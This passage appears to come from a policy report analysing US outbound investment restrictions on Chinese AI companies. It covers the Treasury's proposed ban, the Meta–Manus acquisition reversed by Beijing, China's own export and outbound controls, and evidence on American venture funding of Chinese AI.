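Under the proposal's "control or direction" test, a software company in Singapore could be a covered foreign person even if its Chinese founder owned only 20 per cent of the shares and investors from other countries owned the rest. A shareholder agreement letting the founder choose the chief executive could be enough, because the founder could then direct the management by contract. Under Part 850 the founder's stake would be too small for the company to be covered. If most of the company's engineers worked in Shenzhen, the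 proposal's wider definition of principal place of business might also cover it. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid a repeat of the Manus case, in which it struggled to justify reviewing an American investment in a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

This would make the rule harder to avoid through changes on paper, but also harder to apply. An investor can count shares, but a founder's informal influence over managers leaves few records. The Treasury does not currently intend to publish a list of covered companies, so each investor would have to investigate and decide whether a company is covered.

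The 1260H list takes its name from a section of the 2021 defence act that requires the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Being listed mainly affects a company's dealings with the Pentagon and does not in itself stop Americans from investing in it. The proposal would use the list to prohibit some deals that would otherwise only be notifiable. For example, an American investment in a Wuxi company that assembles and tests ordinary chips would normally be notifiable. According to Rhodium Group, the investment would be prohibited if the company or any of its affiliates or subsidiaries appeared on the list.

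The 1260H provision would change nothing for AI developers, since the proposal prohibits investment in all of them anyway. It would matter to AI only if the Treasury restored a notifiable category in the final rule. The Treasury could then use the list to ban investment in firms with suspected military ties without banning it in the whole sector.

The new reporting duty would affect people such as an American who runs investments for a Japanese manufacturer. Under current rules, if the manufacturer buys into the Wuxi company, the American must stay out of the decision only if the deal would be prohibited for a US person. Under the proposal, the American could direct a notifiable deal but would have to report it personally to the Treasury, which could mean disclosing information the employer considers confidential. The employer might respond by keeping Americans out of all decisions about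 China, and Rhodium Group expects the duty to complicate how firms arrange such recusals.

Sources disagree about the $50,000 floor. Wiseman and Tang wrote that the whole rule would apply only to investments above that amount. Inside BCI, whose account of the text is more detailed, reports that the floor exempts only notifiable deals, as does Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026). On this reading, the floor would not exempt AI investments, so even a $10,000 investment by a private individual in a Chinese AI start-up would be prohibited. So would a repeat of Amidi's investment of about $92,000, which was legal at the time.

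The proposal would still allow some investment in Chinese AI. It keeps the exceptions for publicly traded securities and for limited partners in funds, and it exempts deals under binding capital commitments that investors made before the final rule takes effect. An American could still buy shares in a large listed Chinese company with its own AI laboratory, but could not back a three-person start-up.

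### Why a compute threshold ages

As developers find better methods, the same amount of training compute produces more capable models, but the compute threshold in the rule stays fixed until the Treasury amends it. Rhodium Group says the Treasury decided to drop the thresholds because the technology is moving too fast for a single benchmark to identify advanced models.

Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. This rate is only an illustration. If a model needed C₀ operations at the start, an equally capable model needs

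C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t)

operations after t years. A model that took 10^25 operations in January 2025, and so sat at the general threshold for a ban, could have an equal two years later for 2.5 × 10^24. An investment in its developer would then be notifiable on compute alone. After about 6.6 years, in the second half of 2031, the same ability would take less than 10^23 operations, and the investor would not even have to report the deal under the compute test. If the requirement halved every six months, this would happen in the first half of 2028.

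The upper threshold had this weakness from the start. DeepSeek released V3 a week before Part 850 took effect and reported results comparable to those of leading closed models. Its main training run used only about a third of the operations needed to trigger a ban.

Distillation makes training compute a less reliable guide to a model's ability. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", and the student acquires some of the teacher's skill without repeating its training. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several students of its large R1 reasoning model. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on competition mathematics. Training a model of that size on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, less than half a per cent of the notification threshold. Counting the student's earlier training raises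 the total, but Part 850 does not specify whether the teacher's training counts too. If the teacher belongs to another company, an investor may be unable to find out how much compute was used to train it.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, and further training on problems with checkable answers made it much better at mathematics and programming. Such training adds to the compute count, but the gain in ability can be far out of proportion to the added compute. Other improvements add nothing to the count because they don't involve training. For example, a model may solve harder problems when its user lets it work for longer or connects it to a search engine and a program that runs code.

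As the upper threshold misses more of the models that worry the government, the lower one covers more ordinary companies. A processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training, performs 10^23 operations in about 70,000 hours, which costs about $140,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. Many start-ups with no unusual abilities can afford that, and more will as chips improve, so the lower threshold will produce more reports about models that do not worry the government.

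The Treasury could lower the upper threshold and raise the lower one, since Part 850 already requires it to review them periodically. But each change takes time, and no threshold solves the problem of distillation. The Treasury could also test models' abilities directly, but investors often fund a company before it has a finished model to test. These are good reasons not to rely on compute alone, but they don't show that a flat ban is necessary. The Treasury could have kept the tests for military and surveillance use, which don't depend on compute, and made every other AI investment notifiable.

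### What a flat ban costs in precision

A company in Suzhou makes wheeled robots that carry shelves around warehouses. It has trained a small model to recognise obstacles and choose a route. If the model has 100 million parameters and trained on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, training took about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than one ten-thousandth of the notification threshold. The company sells to online retailers and has no military customers.

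An American investment in this robot maker is probably notifiable today. JD Supra's *New Sheriff in Town* explains that the Treasury planned from its 2024 draft to require notice for AI that controls robotic systems. Part 850 does not define that phrase, however. The investor can make the deal, file a notice within 30 days and take a board seat. The proposal would ban the deal and put the robot maker under the same restriction as a company that builds targeting software for the Chinese army.

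A robot maker that buys its navigation model from another company might still be covered by the proposal. Under Part 850, a firm that only runs someone else's model may not be "developing" an AI system. But the proposal's definition of an SI system includes robots that run on a model, so a firm that designs such a robot could count as a developer even if it has never trained a model. An online shop that trains its own product recommendation model could also be covered. Since a large share of technology companies now train or adapt some model, a ban on investing in AI developers could in practice block most American venture capital investment in Chinese technology.

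Warehouse robots are a reasonable concern because armies could use them too, and military logistics is among the uses that Part 850 already lists. A robot that navigates a retailer's shelves might move ammunition with little change to its software. The company could also find a military customer two years after the American investor joined its board, and the present rule would not make the investor leave. A flat ban deals with this risk because it does not depend on the founders' stated plans. It would also be easier to enforce, since the Treasury would have to show that the company develops an SI system, but not whom the company intended to sell to or how many operations it used.

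But the same argument applies to lorries, batteries and many other civilian products, and the government does not ban investment in all of them. The case for banning investment in the Suzhou company depends on whether an American investor would bring anything the company could not easily get elsewhere. The flat ban applies either way, unless the Treasury exempts the individual deal.

A ban would also deprive the government of information. If the Treasury prohibits all investment in private AI developers, it will stop receiving almost all the AI notices from which it now learns about Chinese companies' products, customers and other investors. Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to take the opposite approach to biotechnology, making most investments notifiable first in order to learn about the risks.

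Few reported deals are at stake, since investors file only about 57 notices a year and some of those concern chips. The ban would also cover an unknown number of investments that today are neither prohibited nor subject to notification, such as those in small companies whose AI has no listed use. It might deter investment in companies that do not develop AI but cannot easily prove that they don't.

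### The arguments over the proposal

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proposal would stop adversaries from using American investment to develop critical technologies and would give investors clarity. The claim about clarity is partly right for AI. An investor would no longer have to estimate training compute or distinguish notifiable military systems from prohibited ones, but would have to decide what counts as developing an SI system and who really directs the company. Jason Chipman, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, told the Associated Press that investors will need "more substantial compliance programs".

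Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the proposal. He says it shows markets that Washington is watching where American capital goes and what capabilities it helps build. He also argues that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". That is a reason to have an outbound programme, and few in Congress now dispute it. It gives less support to a ban on the whole AI sector, because it concerns military capabilities and Part 850 already prohibits investment in AI that its developer intends for military use. To justify the wider ban, supporters must also show that the government cannot reliably tell military from civilian developers. They have a fairly good argument on that point, because Part 850 depends on what Chinese companies tell their investors.

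Well before the proposal, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, commented on the Treasury's 2024 draft. USCBC (2024) urged the government to show restraint in any later expansion, to consult business as rigorously as it had the first time, and to apply new rules only to future deals. It also warned against copying China's own system, which requires companies to notify the government or get its approval for overseas investments in a loosely defined range of sensitive areas. The Treasury has mostly met the request about future deals. The proposed AI ban follows the warning about loose definitions less closely, since "any SI system" is a much wider category than the one it would replace.

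The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), an American group that campaigns for stronger patent rights, supports the Treasury's security aims but raised concerns in October about unintended consequences for American biotechnology (C4IP, 2026). According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), the proposed ban extends to companies that use biological systems to make pharmaceutical compounds, including vaccines and small-molecule drugs. The Treasury acknowledges that such restrictions could create public health risks or harm American businesses, and it has asked for comments on how to target the restrictions. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners for similar rules because of a worry that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese research while their European competitors kept it.

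The Treasury can still narrow the AI ban before March. It could exempt companies that only install other firms' models, set a minimum level of ability for an SI system, or keep civilian robots in a notifiable category. Ryan Majerus, a former American trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process" and expects the changes to bring stricter enforcement.

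## Companies that relocate, and China's controls on outgoing technology

The American rules apply to companies with ties to China, and a company can try to shed those ties by moving abroad. The makers of Manus did this. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research and website building with little human help. In 2025 its makers moved from China to Singapore and sold the business to Meta. Four months later, the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the sale.

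### Benchmark's investment and the move to Singapore

Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022, developed the early version of Manus. According to an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, published by Chambers, the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025, but a Singapore company with almost the same name had existed since about 2023. Manus launched in March 2025. Within weeks, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it, and a Benchmark partner joined the board.

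In May the Treasury asked Benchmark whether Part 850 covered the deal, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Benchmark had not filed a notice, because several law firms had advised that the rule did not apply. The lawyers argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models, so its makers were not developing AI. They also argued that the company was not Chinese, because its parent was registered in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China.

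Despite its registration in the Cayman Islands, the company could still have counted as Chinese under the rule's other tests, based on where its managers worked or who owned it. Mondaq, a legal news service, described Manus at the time as headquartered in Beijing, and its earlier backers included the Chinese investors Tencent and HSG.

The lawyers had a better case on the wrapper argument. Part 850 counts "substantive modification" of a model as development, and Manus fine-tuned some of the models behind a product it sold. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the changes were substantive. If they were, Benchmark may well have had to report the deal, because Alibaba, one of Manus's suppliers, trains its larger models with far more than 10^23 operations. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, wrote that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", but Part 850 has no test for abilities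 that a developer gets by combining existing models with tools.

The deal would probably have been legal even if the rule covered it, so the dispute was mostly about whether Benchmark had to file a form with the Treasury. The Treasury has announced no penalty against Benchmark. Rhodium Group links the Treasury's difficulty to the company's move to Singapore, but the inquiry began before the move.

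Manus moved its headquarters and core team that summer and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. A later American investor could argue that the company's main place of business was Singapore, but the ownership test would still apply. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal would make that argument harder because it widens the test of Chinese control.

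### Meta's purchase and the order to undo it

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The buyer was American, so CFIUS had nothing to review. The outbound rule, Part 850, was not much of an obstacle either, because it exempts an American purchase of all the Chinese-held stakes in a company if the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. The transfer also ran in the opposite direction from those the rule is meant to prevent, since an American company was gaining engineers and a product that came from China.

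Beijing objected for the same reason. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on export controls, technology trade and outbound investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). On 27 April an office under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) relayed the order in one sentence. The order gives no reasons.

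The office used the security review of foreign investment, China's version of inbound screening, rather than any of the laws the ministry had listed. In effect, it treated an American company's purchase of a Singapore company as foreign investment in China.

Chambers plausibly reconstructs the legal reasoning behind the order. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in the country "directly or indirectly", and the security review applies when a foreigner gains actual control of a business in important information technology. The order refers to the acquisition of the Manus "project" and names no company. On this reading, the research in Beijing, the transfer of staff and the Singapore company were all parts of one project with Chinese origins. Meta maintained that the deal met all legal requirements, according to Quartz (2026). Chinese law allows no appeal against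 a security review decision, so no court will settle the dispute.

The American and Chinese tests therefore gave different weight to the same facts about the company.

| Connection to China | American rule in force | China's review of the Meta deal |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Enough on its own if in China | Incorporation in Singapore did not prevent review |
| Main place of business | Enough on its own if in China at the time of the deal | The move to Singapore did not prevent review |
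| Ownership | Enough if Chinese persons hold at least half | No published threshold; the buyer's gain of control probably prompted the review |
| Founders' nationality | Counts mainly through their shares and votes | No published role |
| Origin of the technology | No test | Probably the main basis for jurisdiction |

The United States, like China, has disregarded a company's foreign registration. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, is also a Cayman company, and in 2020 the American government ordered it to sell TikTok's American business after a CFIUS review.

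Beijing had no obvious way to force a Singapore company to hand back its shares, but it could put pressure on the founders. Quartz, citing Reuters, reports that officials called Xiao and Ji to Beijing in March and then barred them from leaving the country. But the *Wall Street Journal*, as Chambers summarises it, described guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the Commerce Ministry said in April that it was not aware of the matter.

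Meta complied, and by June it had cut Manus off from its data systems (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Tencent and other original shareholders then bought the company back, as Caixin reported in August (*Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus*, 2026). In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus told some customers that it would delete the data they had generated since Meta's purchase, though they could back it up and restore it later. It is much less clear whether Meta could give back what its staff had learned from eight months of ownership.

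In October the parent company raised more than US$500 million. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026; the title uses Singapore dollars) names Boyu Capital and IDG Capital as the lead investors, joined by Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, but does not list Benchmark. *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投* (可, 2026) identifies the parent that announced the round as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, the company where the work began. The owners have also considered a joint venture incorporated in China and a Hong Kong share listing.

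Relocation thus went some way towards getting Manus out of American screening, but it did not get the company out of China's reach.

### China's controls on technology, companies and people

China's main export control for technical knowledge is its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. A company may not export a prohibited technology and needs a licence to export a restricted one. According to Chambers, the catalogue's entry on information processing restricts speech recognition, speech synthesis and AI interaction interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or China's minority languages. It is unclear whether anything in Manus met that description, which may be why the authorities chose another law.

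The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a second instrument, the Regulation on Outbound Investment, which came into force on 1 July 2026 and is translated in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*. China already required its investors to register most foreign investments and to seek approval for those in sensitive countries or sectors. The regulation adds a national security review and, unlike the American programme, is meant to keep Chinese firms from taking technology with them when they expand abroad.

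The regulation affects relocation in two ways. It counts individuals as investors, and according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), even a founder who is not a Chinese citizen may qualify by spending time in China to manage the business. It also bars companies from sending a prohibited technology abroad by posting engineers there, training foreign staff or giving technical guidance over the internet, and requires a licence to send a restricted technology in these ways. Before July, some companies had treated these practices as a legal grey area.

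Suppose the Hangzhou start-up wants to move its engineers to Singapore this winter. If its image analysis software is not in the catalogue, the ban on transfers through staff does not apply. The security review might still apply, because it covers any outbound investment that may affect national security. Officials can order an investor to sell even after a deal has closed. The government has not yet published the review's thresholds and procedure, so the founders cannot know in advance whether they need clearance.

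Geopolitechs notes speculation that the Manus case prompted the regulation, though the official texts do not mention the case. Drafting took more than a year, so it must have begun before Meta bought Manus. The case can at most have sped up the drafting or made the rules stricter.

China has also tightened its controls on people leaving the country. Since 15 September 2026, officials have been able to bar someone from leaving on suspicion of breaking export control or technology trade rules in a way that threatens industrial or technological security, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). Press reports describe a broader practice that is harder to confirm than this public rule. *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, an article in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, says that leading AI researchers, start-up founders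 and executives need Beijing's permission for any foreign trip, even a short private one, and that the requirement now extends to their spouses and children.

The evidence for limits on foreign funding is weaker still. Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology firms to reject American capital unless the government approved it. Reuters, relaying the report, names the AI developers Moonshot and StepFun among them. The report relies on anonymous sources, and The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* notes that no Chinese official confirmed it. Published policy, however, points in a similar direction. The law firm Withers describes how China's securities regulator is pushing domestic companies to list directly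 in Hong Kong rather than through the offshore holding companies that foreign investors have traditionally favoured.

Rhodium Group believes China is expanding its outbound restrictions as the United States expands its own, and expects the two sets of rules to strain the countries' already shaky truce.

### When both governments restrict the same deal

Even where Part 850 would let the Californian venture firm invest in the Hangzhou start-up, the reported Chinese guidance might require the start-up to seek approval, which Beijing could refuse. Under the Treasury's proposal, the investment would be illegal for the American firm even if Beijing approved it.

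Relocating used to offer a Chinese start-up a way around American investment restrictions, but the American and Chinese rules now conflict. To become acceptable to American investors, the start-up would have to move its management and main activities out of China and reduce Chinese ownership and control. Those steps are the most likely to draw scrutiny from China's reviewers. If the founders leave enough of the business in China to satisfy Beijing, the company may still count as Chinese under the American rules.

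Foreign investors may also face penalties in China for obeying their own governments. The Chinese regulation allows countermeasures against foreigners who interrupt ordinary dealings with Chinese companies or discriminate against Chinese investors, and Mayer Brown warns that complying with another country's restrictions on Chinese investors could trigger them. If the regulation is read broadly, a fund that withdrew from a signed deal because of the Treasury's rule might lose the right to invest or trade in China. The risk is theoretical so far, and Beijing has reason to use the power sparingly if it still wants foreign capital.

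China is arguably now doing some of what US investment limits are meant to do. If the guidance on American capital is real, it stops some of the investments that the US outbound rule (Part 850) stops, and others that the rule permits. Chinese officials are also better placed than the US Treasury to find out who owns a Chinese start-up. After the Manus order, the company's newly announced backers did not include the American fund that had worried Washington.

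Even with an approval requirement, Chinese officials can admit an American investor when they expect China to benefit. These may be the investors whose contacts and management skill would help a Chinese company most, so the United States could not rely on Chinese officials to refuse them.

The American and Chinese governments want opposite things when it comes to people and companies. Asked about the Benchmark deal at a Senate hearing in May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that America's main advantage in digital technology had been to attract the world's best people and give them access to venture capital. Meta's purchase of Manus worked in roughly that way, but Beijing reversed it. Manus's annualised revenue had meanwhile grown fivefold since Meta bought it, to about $500 million, according to a June report in *The Information* cited by AsiaOne.

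The claim that the controls entrench separation has more support. *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) presents the order as a sign of how far the two countries are drifting apart over AI. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said the lesson for founders was that "if you start in China, you stay in China" (IBTimes UK, *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*). *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary published by the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian, disputes this, arguing that the order does not stop AI companies from going abroad. There is some support for that argument, since Manus still serves customers worldwide and stores their data in the United States and Singapore. The separation is clearer in who may own and fund a Chinese AI company than in who may use its products.

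Clark's lesson could also lead some founders to leave China before they build anything there. An engineer who starts a company in Singapore, with no earlier research in Beijing, gives the NDRC much less basis for a review. The company could also fall outside Part 850, depending on who owned it. The travel limits make this harder for engineers who are already well known but would do little to stop a student who is already abroad.

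## Does withholding American investment slow Chinese AI?

Manus found new money without Benchmark, but one company's success does not show whether Chinese AI companies in general need American investors. The American rule can slow the sector only if American investors brought Chinese companies something valuable, the rule has made them stop investing, and the companies cannot get the same thing elsewhere. There is fairly good evidence on how much Americans used to invest, less on what their help was worth, and very little that isolates the effect of the rule.

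### How much American money went into Chinese AI

In February 2023, six months before Biden's order, Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a count of investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. They used Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding. Of the 2,299 deals they found, 401, or about 17 per cent, included at least one American investor. Those 401 deals involved 167 American investors and raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37 per cent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised in those years.

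The 37 per cent, or $40.2 billion, is the full value of the funding rounds that American investors joined, including money from other investors, because each investor's share is unknown. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round and Chinese investors supplied the rest, the whole $100 million is counted. If Americans supplied a fifth of the money in the rounds they joined, they contributed about $8 billion, or 7 per cent of all funding. If they supplied half, they contributed about $20 billion, or 18 per cent.

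Others have dropped this caveat. *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), from CNAS, the think tank where Kilcrease works, states that 243 American investors put $40.29 billion into 474 Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2023. That total is so close to CSET's that it probably also counts whole funding rounds, including money from non-American investors.

CSET found that rounds with an American investor averaged about $100 million, against $37 million for the others. American investors may have drawn in more money from elsewhere, or they may have chosen companies that were already attractive. Most funding was Chinese in any case. In the deals without Americans, Chinese investors acting alone supplied at least 71 per cent of the money and made 92 per cent of the transactions.

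American activity was also concentrated in a few firms. According to the Taipei Times (2023), GGV Capital of California made 43 of the investments, followed by the investment arms of the chip companies Qualcomm (13) and Intel (11). CSET updated the study two weeks later with new information from Qualcomm, so Qualcomm's count may have changed.

PitchBook, the data company whose figures the Treasury used for its cost estimate, shows a much smaller foreign share. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) found from PitchBook's data that deals with any foreign investor made up at most 9 to 10 per cent of the value of Chinese AI venture deals between 2018 and 2021. That is hard to reconcile with 37 per cent for Americans alone. The most likely explanation is that the two databases classify the Chinese arms of American firms differently. Sequoia Capital China, for example,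 had a Californian firm's name and many American investors, but its head was Chinese and its offices were in China.

The same ambiguity affects the best-known congressional investigation. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP’s Investors* (2024) found that GGV, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Walden International had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies that worked with the military, took part in human rights abuses or strengthened China's chip industry. More than $1 billion of the total went to ByteDance. The committee considers the $3 billion a large underestimate because it studied only five firms and received incomplete records. But it also counted investments from renminbi funds, and Sequoia told it that Sequoia Capital China's renminbi funds had no American limited partners. Some of the $3 billion was therefore probably Chinese money managed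 by firms with American names.

### What the investors added besides money

Even a small American share could matter if the investors brought the expertise and contacts that the official rationale depends on. CSET found that 91 per cent of the American deals were at venture capital stages, when a company is young and advice is likely to be most useful.

Economists have long tried to separate the help that venture investors give from their skill in picking good companies. Morten Sørensen's *How Smart Is Smart Money?* (2007), a study of American start-ups, found that companies with more experienced investors were more likely to go public. About a third of the difference came from the investors' influence after investing, and the rest from their getting into better companies. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), by Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend, isolated that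 influence using new airline routes that shortened the trip between an investor and a company it had already backed. After a route opened, the company tended to produce more patents and was more likely to go public or be bought. Investors' help therefore seems to be real, though simply comparing companies with and without good investors exaggerates its effect. Neither study covers American investors in Chinese companies, where distance and language might make the help less useful, or might make it more useful because it is harder to get.

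The House Select Committee on the CCP collected examples of investors helping Chinese companies expand abroad, manage the business, hire, and gain credibility with other investors. Its most detailed case is Lip-Bu Tan, the founder of Walden and a former chief executive of Cadence, an American maker of chip design software. Tan sat on the boards of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and AMEC, which makes chip production equipment. Tan said the help to AMEC included advice on planning and team building, introductions to shareholders and partners, and work on finding customers. GGV set up financial training with Tsinghua University for companies it had invested in, and one of those companies said that GGV's American partners took Chinese founders to Silicon Valley to meet useful people.

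Much of this evidence comes from the investors, who have a reason to tell founders that they offer more than money. Their statements to the committee deserve more weight, because they had a reason to play down their role there. Even so, Walden told the committee that it often helped its companies find staff and other investors. The committee does not compare these companies with similar Chinese companies that had no American backer, so its examples cannot show how much difference the help made. Its strongest examples also concern chips. They fit Kilcrease's argument that running a chip plant takes scarce management skill, but a laboratory that trains language models may need that kind of help much less.

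The evidence on credibility is a little more specific. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Luong (2024) described a Chinese AI chip company that Intel's investment arm had backed. The investment raised the company's profile, and a state-backed venture firm in Zhuhai then invested too. In a case like this, a small American investment can help direct Chinese state money, so counting only the American dollars misses most of its effect. But this is one case, and the Zhuhai firm might have invested anyway.

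Chinese investors would keep some of the know-how they gained from American firms even if American investment stopped. *Examining US Investments in China* (Gao, 2023) describes how American dollar funds brought capital and other resources to Chinese venture investing as it grew over two decades. Leia Wang, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, adds in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign firms introduced the practice of making risky investments in stages. Chinese investors who learned the business at an American firm can now teach it to a start-up without American involvement. Most of that learning happened before the rule, so the rule's benefit today is smaller than a history of American venture capital in China would suggest.

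The rule does not stop all personal contact either. The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises* reports that American venture capitalists have slashed their investments in Chinese start-ups, but many still spend weeks in China meeting founders. Investors without a stake have less reason to help founders, though the visits could preserve some of the networks.

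### The retreat that came before the rule

Chinese AI companies raised far less venture capital in 2025, the rule's first year, than in 2021. Most of the fall came well before the rule, as PitchBook's figures in Tng and George show.

| Year | Venture funding for Chinese AI | Deals | Changes that could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | 1,408 | Beijing fines Alibaba and begins a wider campaign against its internet companies |
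| 2022 | $12.1 billion | 1,170 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 1,019 | Sequoia and GGV announce that they will split off their Chinese businesses; Biden signs the outbound order |
| 2024 | $11.0 billion | 917 | The Treasury publishes its final rule |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 1,013 | The rule takes effect; Beijing sets up a national AI fund |

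Funding fell by almost half in 2022, before the order existed, and foreign investors were already leaving. According to Wang, deals that included a foreign investor made up 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture investment by value in 2018, across all sectors, and roughly 20 per cent in 2023. Wang gives several reasons besides tension between the two governments. New Chinese rules on asset management in 2018 cut off the largest source of private domestic money. The 2021 campaign against technology companies, and Beijing's investigation of the ride-hailing company DiDi as it pursued a New York listing, made it harder for investors to sell their shares at a profit. An American auditing law also threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Investors have little reason to buy shares they don't expect to be able to sell, even if the Treasury allows it.

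Some of the retreat may still be an early effect of American policy. Wang reports that many international firms separated from their Chinese arms, shrank them or left in anticipation of the order's enforcement. Dollar funds accounted for nearly 14 per cent of the money raised by Chinese venture funds in 2021 and barely 1 per cent by early 2025. If investors left because they expected the rule, comparing 2024 with 2025 would miss most of its effect.

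The fund splits show how hard it is to assign a cause. Sequoia announced its split in the summer of 2023, and its Chinese business became HongShan, or HSG, one of the backers of Manus. GGV announced its split shortly after the House Select Committee on the CCP made its investigation public, so the firm may have been reacting to Congress as much as to the White House. The committee expected the splits to reduce the flow of American expertise but was less sure they would reduce the flow of money. In 2023 American investors were still the largest single source of capital for Sequoia's Chinese business, and the split did not require them to withdraw it.

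PitchBook's newest figures, which cover all foreign investors rather than Americans alone, do not show a further retreat. Deals with a foreign participant rose from 3.7 per cent of the value of Chinese AI venture deals in 2023 (about $0.3 billion) to 7.1 per cent in 2025 (about $0.7 billion). The share was 21.6 per cent in the first months of 2026, but that could reflect very few deals, because Chinese AI companies had raised only $9.1 billion by 12 April, and $2 billion of that went to Rokid, which makes augmented-reality glasses. The rise in foreign investment is more likely to have happened because DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made Chinese AI more attractive to investors from other countries than because of the rule. Neither these figures nor the notifications that the Treasury receives, which leave out prohibited, exempt and unreported deals, can rule out that American investment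 fell sharply at the same time.

Beijing's own restrictions make 2026 even harder to interpret. If Chinese agencies did tell leading AI companies in April to refuse American capital without approval, either government could have caused a later fall in American investment. Chip policy also changed, and The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026) reports that Chinese technology shares fell in November after the new limits on remote access to advanced chips and a suspension of some Nvidia shipments.

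### Where the money comes from now

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a Chinese laboratory that did not need American investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for the early work, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The company did not have to please venture capitalists, and it published V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, in the weeks around the rule's start date. DeepSeek shows that a capable team with a rich owner can manage without the mentoring that American funds offer. But few founders have a hedge fund, and DeepSeek itself has since turned to outside money. Dina (2026) reported in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* that it had raised a record $7.4 billion by June. By September it was preparing to list in Shanghai at a reported valuation of $74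 billion.

Other model developers have relied on large private rounds. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised $700 million in January 2026, and StepFun raised between $567 million and $717 million, depending on the source. According to Fortune (2026), state-backed investors anchored some of the biggest rounds, and private Chinese investors joined them. Chinese AI start-ups raised more than 110 billion yuan ($16.2 billion) in the first quarter of 2026, 185 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the Beijing research firm Zero2IPO, as cited by OODA Loop. PitchBook's total for nearly the same period is much lower, probably because it counts fewer kinds of deal. Zero2IPO's figure for that quarter is nearly three times the $5.7 billion that rounds with American participation raised from all investors in an average year between 2015 and 2021.

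Government money has grown fastest where private investors withdrew. Wang reports that state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024. In January 2025 Beijing created a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for young AI companies, and within a year it added a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) venture fund for AI and other priority sectors. Tng and George count more than 140 AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. Comparisons of private investment omit much of this money. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which use public money to draw private investors into favoured industries, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023.

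State money may be a poor replacement for a good venture investor. Wang finds that local officials, who change posts every three to five years, favour projects that can show results before their next move. Many also require companies to put some of the money back into the local economy. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private equity deals let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, such as a listing date, and about two thirds of the time the founder is personally liable. This gives founders reason to avoid slow, uncertain research. Luong adds that waste, corruption and poor coordination often affect the guidance funds, and that some regions set up AI funds despite having few AI companies. Any lasting damage from the departure of American investors would probably appear in the kind of projects that get money rather than in the total invested. The rule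 caused at most part of that damage, because investors began to leave years before it.

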